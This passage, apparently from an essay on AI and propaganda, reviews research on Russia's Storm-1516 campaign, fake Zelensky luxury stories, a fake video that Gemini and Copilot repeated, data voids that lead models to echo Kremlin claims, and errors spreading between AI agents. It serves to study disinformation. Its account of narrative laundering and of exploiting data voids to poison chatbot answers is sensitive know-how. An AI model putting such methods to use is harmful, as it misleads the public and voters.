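Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it began using AI. AI helped the site publish more articles on more topics, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as before. That doesn't mean more people read the site.

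Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories, seems to have found paying influencers more useful than running bot networks. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) reports that the French government agency Viginum examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks. The campaign sometimes published a story through a fake account first, then paid influencers with large followings to spread it. Heute's *Studie zeigt ganzes Ausmaß der Desinformation auf X* (2026) describes a study of millions of posts in which a tiny group of accounts also spread much of the disinformation about the war in Ukraine.

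Posting in volume probably does increase a message's influence in some places. On a platform that promotes whatever gets the most likes, fake accounts can get a post shown to many real people. An AI system that searches the web for an obscure topic may find only planted pages, even if few people have read them. On a topic that many trusted outlets cover, an extra thousand messages from unknown accounts should matter much less.

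### Eleven invented purchases

Warren and colleagues at Clemson University measured what Storm-1516's spending achieved. They followed 11 false stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, which claimed that Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries such as a yacht, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The stories were easy to track because hardly anyone had previously used words like "Cartier" when discussing Zelensky. For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks after.

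The table shows the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Time since release | Posts about Zelensky on X that used the story's keywords | Posts about Zelensky on X that alleged corruption | Google searches about Zelensky that used the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
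| Third week | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| Fourth week | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |

The middle column shows that the share of posts alleging corruption rose from about 10% to 17% for a week, so the stories didn't just replace other accusations of corruption. Each effect was short, but the campaign kept releasing stories. Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 stories raised the share of such posts by about a tenth over the year and a half.

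Fake accounts could have inflated the figures for X. But the results were similar when the researchers left out the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers, and the rise in Google searches suggests that real people were curious. An AI model sorted the posts and missed many accusations that human readers caught, so the corruption figures are approximate. The results are also valid only if nothing else in the same weeks made people talk about corruption.

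Fact-checkers examined nearly every story, often quickly. Yet posts debunking corruption claims made up only about 0.3% of posts about Zelensky on X, while posts supporting the claims made up about 10%. The fact-checks were missing from most of the conversation, though they may still have persuaded the people who read them.

The study is also some of the best evidence against premise 6. Researchers and journalists had publicly identified the campaign by late 2023, but its stories still spread in 2024. Exposure did little to discredit the source, because most people never saw where the stories came from. In a technique Warren and colleagues call narrative laundering, the campaign plants a story, passes it through increasingly respectable-looking outlets and influencers, and waits for ordinary users to repeat it. An influencer who posts a false story may lose some followers, but the campaign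 can hire another one.

### Attention without persuasion

A search for "Zelensky yacht" shows that someone has heard the story. They may believe it or want to check it. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the study, told Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that the Russians were trying to change the conversation and not necessarily what anyone thought.

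This could still affect policy if politicians mistake what people are discussing for what their voters believe. Warren and colleagues cite research which found that, on Twitter, American legislators followed their supporters' choice of topics more than they influenced it. They also note that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story when she argued against aid to Ukraine. But Greene had opposed that aid long before the story appeared, so the story may only have given her another justification. The study doesn't show that any vote in Congress changed.

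Researchers who looked for changes in belief have mostly found none. In 2020, Christopher Bail and colleagues studied American Twitter users who had interacted with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that created fake American personas. The study found no sign that these interactions had changed the users' political attitudes or behaviour. The users most likely to interact with the accounts already had strong political views, which may have left little room for change.

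Gregory Eady and colleagues studied the same Russian company's posts during the 2016 election and found no relationship between seeing them and changes in attitudes or voting. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. If the average user had seen 100 of the posts, that 1% would have seen 7,000 each and everyone else about 30. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, and people saw far more posts from news media and politicians than from the company. In the averaging model, $b$ would be large for a few people who already agreed with the campaign and close to zero for most others.

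Warren and colleagues object that such studies compare people who saw the original posts with people who didn't. If a friend retells the story in her own words, it reaches people in both groups, and the comparison misses its effect. The objection is good, but it shows only that an effect could exist. The studies by Bail and Eady also cover posts that people wrote before language models were any good, so we can't assume that today's AI campaigns are just as ineffective. Nor can we assume that these campaigns work because their messages do well in experiments, where participants are paid for their attention. DiResta still treated the question as open in October 2026.

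It seems that campaigns can change what people talk about for a week or two, but nobody has shown that they change many people's beliefs. This is better for people trying to correct the debate than a lasting false consensus would be, but they still have to spend their time on the campaign's topics instead of their own.

### A fake video reaches the chatbots

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516.

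The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the matter. The false claim had moved from an unknown account to products that many people trust without the campaign having to pay an influencer, though it isn't clear that the campaign planned this.

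The chatbots failed at a time when almost nobody had published a rebuttal. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested topics, about 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin. GDI chose subjects on which the models were likely to fail, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how often they mislead an ordinary user.

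NPR and the company NewsGuard got more encouraging results from a broader test, in which they asked chatbots and search engines about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse.

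These findings are consistent with each other if chatbots are good at repeating existing corrections but do poorly when there are none. In that case, chatbots make early corrections more valuable, because one published rebuttal can change the answers many people get. They also make the first hours after a false claim more dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that chatbots should warn users when they have found little reliable information, which seems sensible and wouldn't require them to determine whether the claim is true.

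### Errors that return as raw material

AI-written articles can also become sources for other AI systems. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with four language models that wrote short articles over five rounds. In each round the models read texts, most of which contained a false claim. From the third round on, one group also read the articles it had just written, while a comparison group read outside material in their place.

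By the last round, articles in the first group were 7.3 percentage points more likely to contain the complete false claim, but 8.3 points less likely to endorse it. The models had come to present the claim more cautiously while keeping its details. For example, an article might say that accounts differ about where an event took place and give both the right and the wrong location. No sentence in it is false, but it still passes the wrong location on to the next writer.

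Liu then removed the false details from the recycled articles to see whether later ones would improve. They mostly didn't, because the outside texts kept supplying the same error. The simulation used six false items for every two accurate ones. It therefore shows how an error could persist under a heavy, constant supply of noise, not how often this happens on the real web. The results also varied between facts and models. Still, they suggest that a fact-checker who looks only for articles that endorse a false claim could miss much of what keeps it in circulation.

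AI systems can also pass errors to one another in conversation. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three AI agents discuss a question after some of them had read a misleading passage. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. The researchers compared each discussion with a majority vote among three agents that had the same information but never talked.

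When one agent in three was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On questions of moral judgment it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the agents voted at the end. The two uninformed agents outvoted the third when there was no discussion, but the misinformed agent sometimes won them over when they talked, so their errors were no longer independent. It did so because it disagreed with the others more often and had more chances to change their minds, not because it was unusually persuasive.

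When two or all three agents were misinformed, discussion usually did better than voting, by up to 24 points. The averaging model doesn't account for this, because in it talking never adds evidence. The agents had some knowledge of their own, and arguing could bring it out. The same is presumably true of people on subjects they know something about. When the agents voted, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable also recovered up to 18 points, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

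### When people stop believing anyone

People who know that a debate is full of noise may decide to trust all sources less. In the averaging model, if they halve the weights they give to the accurate and noisy sources, from 2% and 6% to 1% and 3%, opinion still settles at three-quarters noise but takes about twice as long to get there. If they cut only the accurate source's weight to 1% and leave the noisy source's at 6%, the share of noise rises to 86%. Distrust reduces the share of noise only if people cut the noisy source's weight by a larger proportion than the accurate source's.

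General distrust also makes it easier to deny the truth. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a written report of a scandal misinformation won back some support, but the same excuse didn't work against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the excuse may work better against video now.

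Efforts to fight misinformation can add to the problem. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested several common approaches, including media literacy tips, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People became less likely to believe both false and true claims. Fact-checks of specific claims barely reduced belief in true claims in the pandemic experiments.

Whether blanket distrust makes someone better informed depends on how much of what she reads is false. Suppose she believes 80% of the true claims she sees and 40% of the false ones, and then becomes more suspicious, so that both figures fall by 20 percentage points. The table shows how many of 100 claims she gets wrong.

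| False claims among the 100 | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 38 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 36 | 24 |

When most claims are true, a distrustful reader mainly loses by rejecting good information, but distrust is sensible when most are false, even though she then also ignores more of the people who are right. A flood of noise could therefore lead readers to ignore accurate speakers without changing anyone's opinion about the subject.

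Accurate speakers can protect themselves only if people can tell them apart from the rest. Subscribers stayed with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* even though the quiz about AI pictures had made them trust it slightly less. The pharmacist's regular customers may also stay with him, since they have known him for years, but a stranger who reads his explanation online can't distinguish him from any other account with an opinion about a drug.
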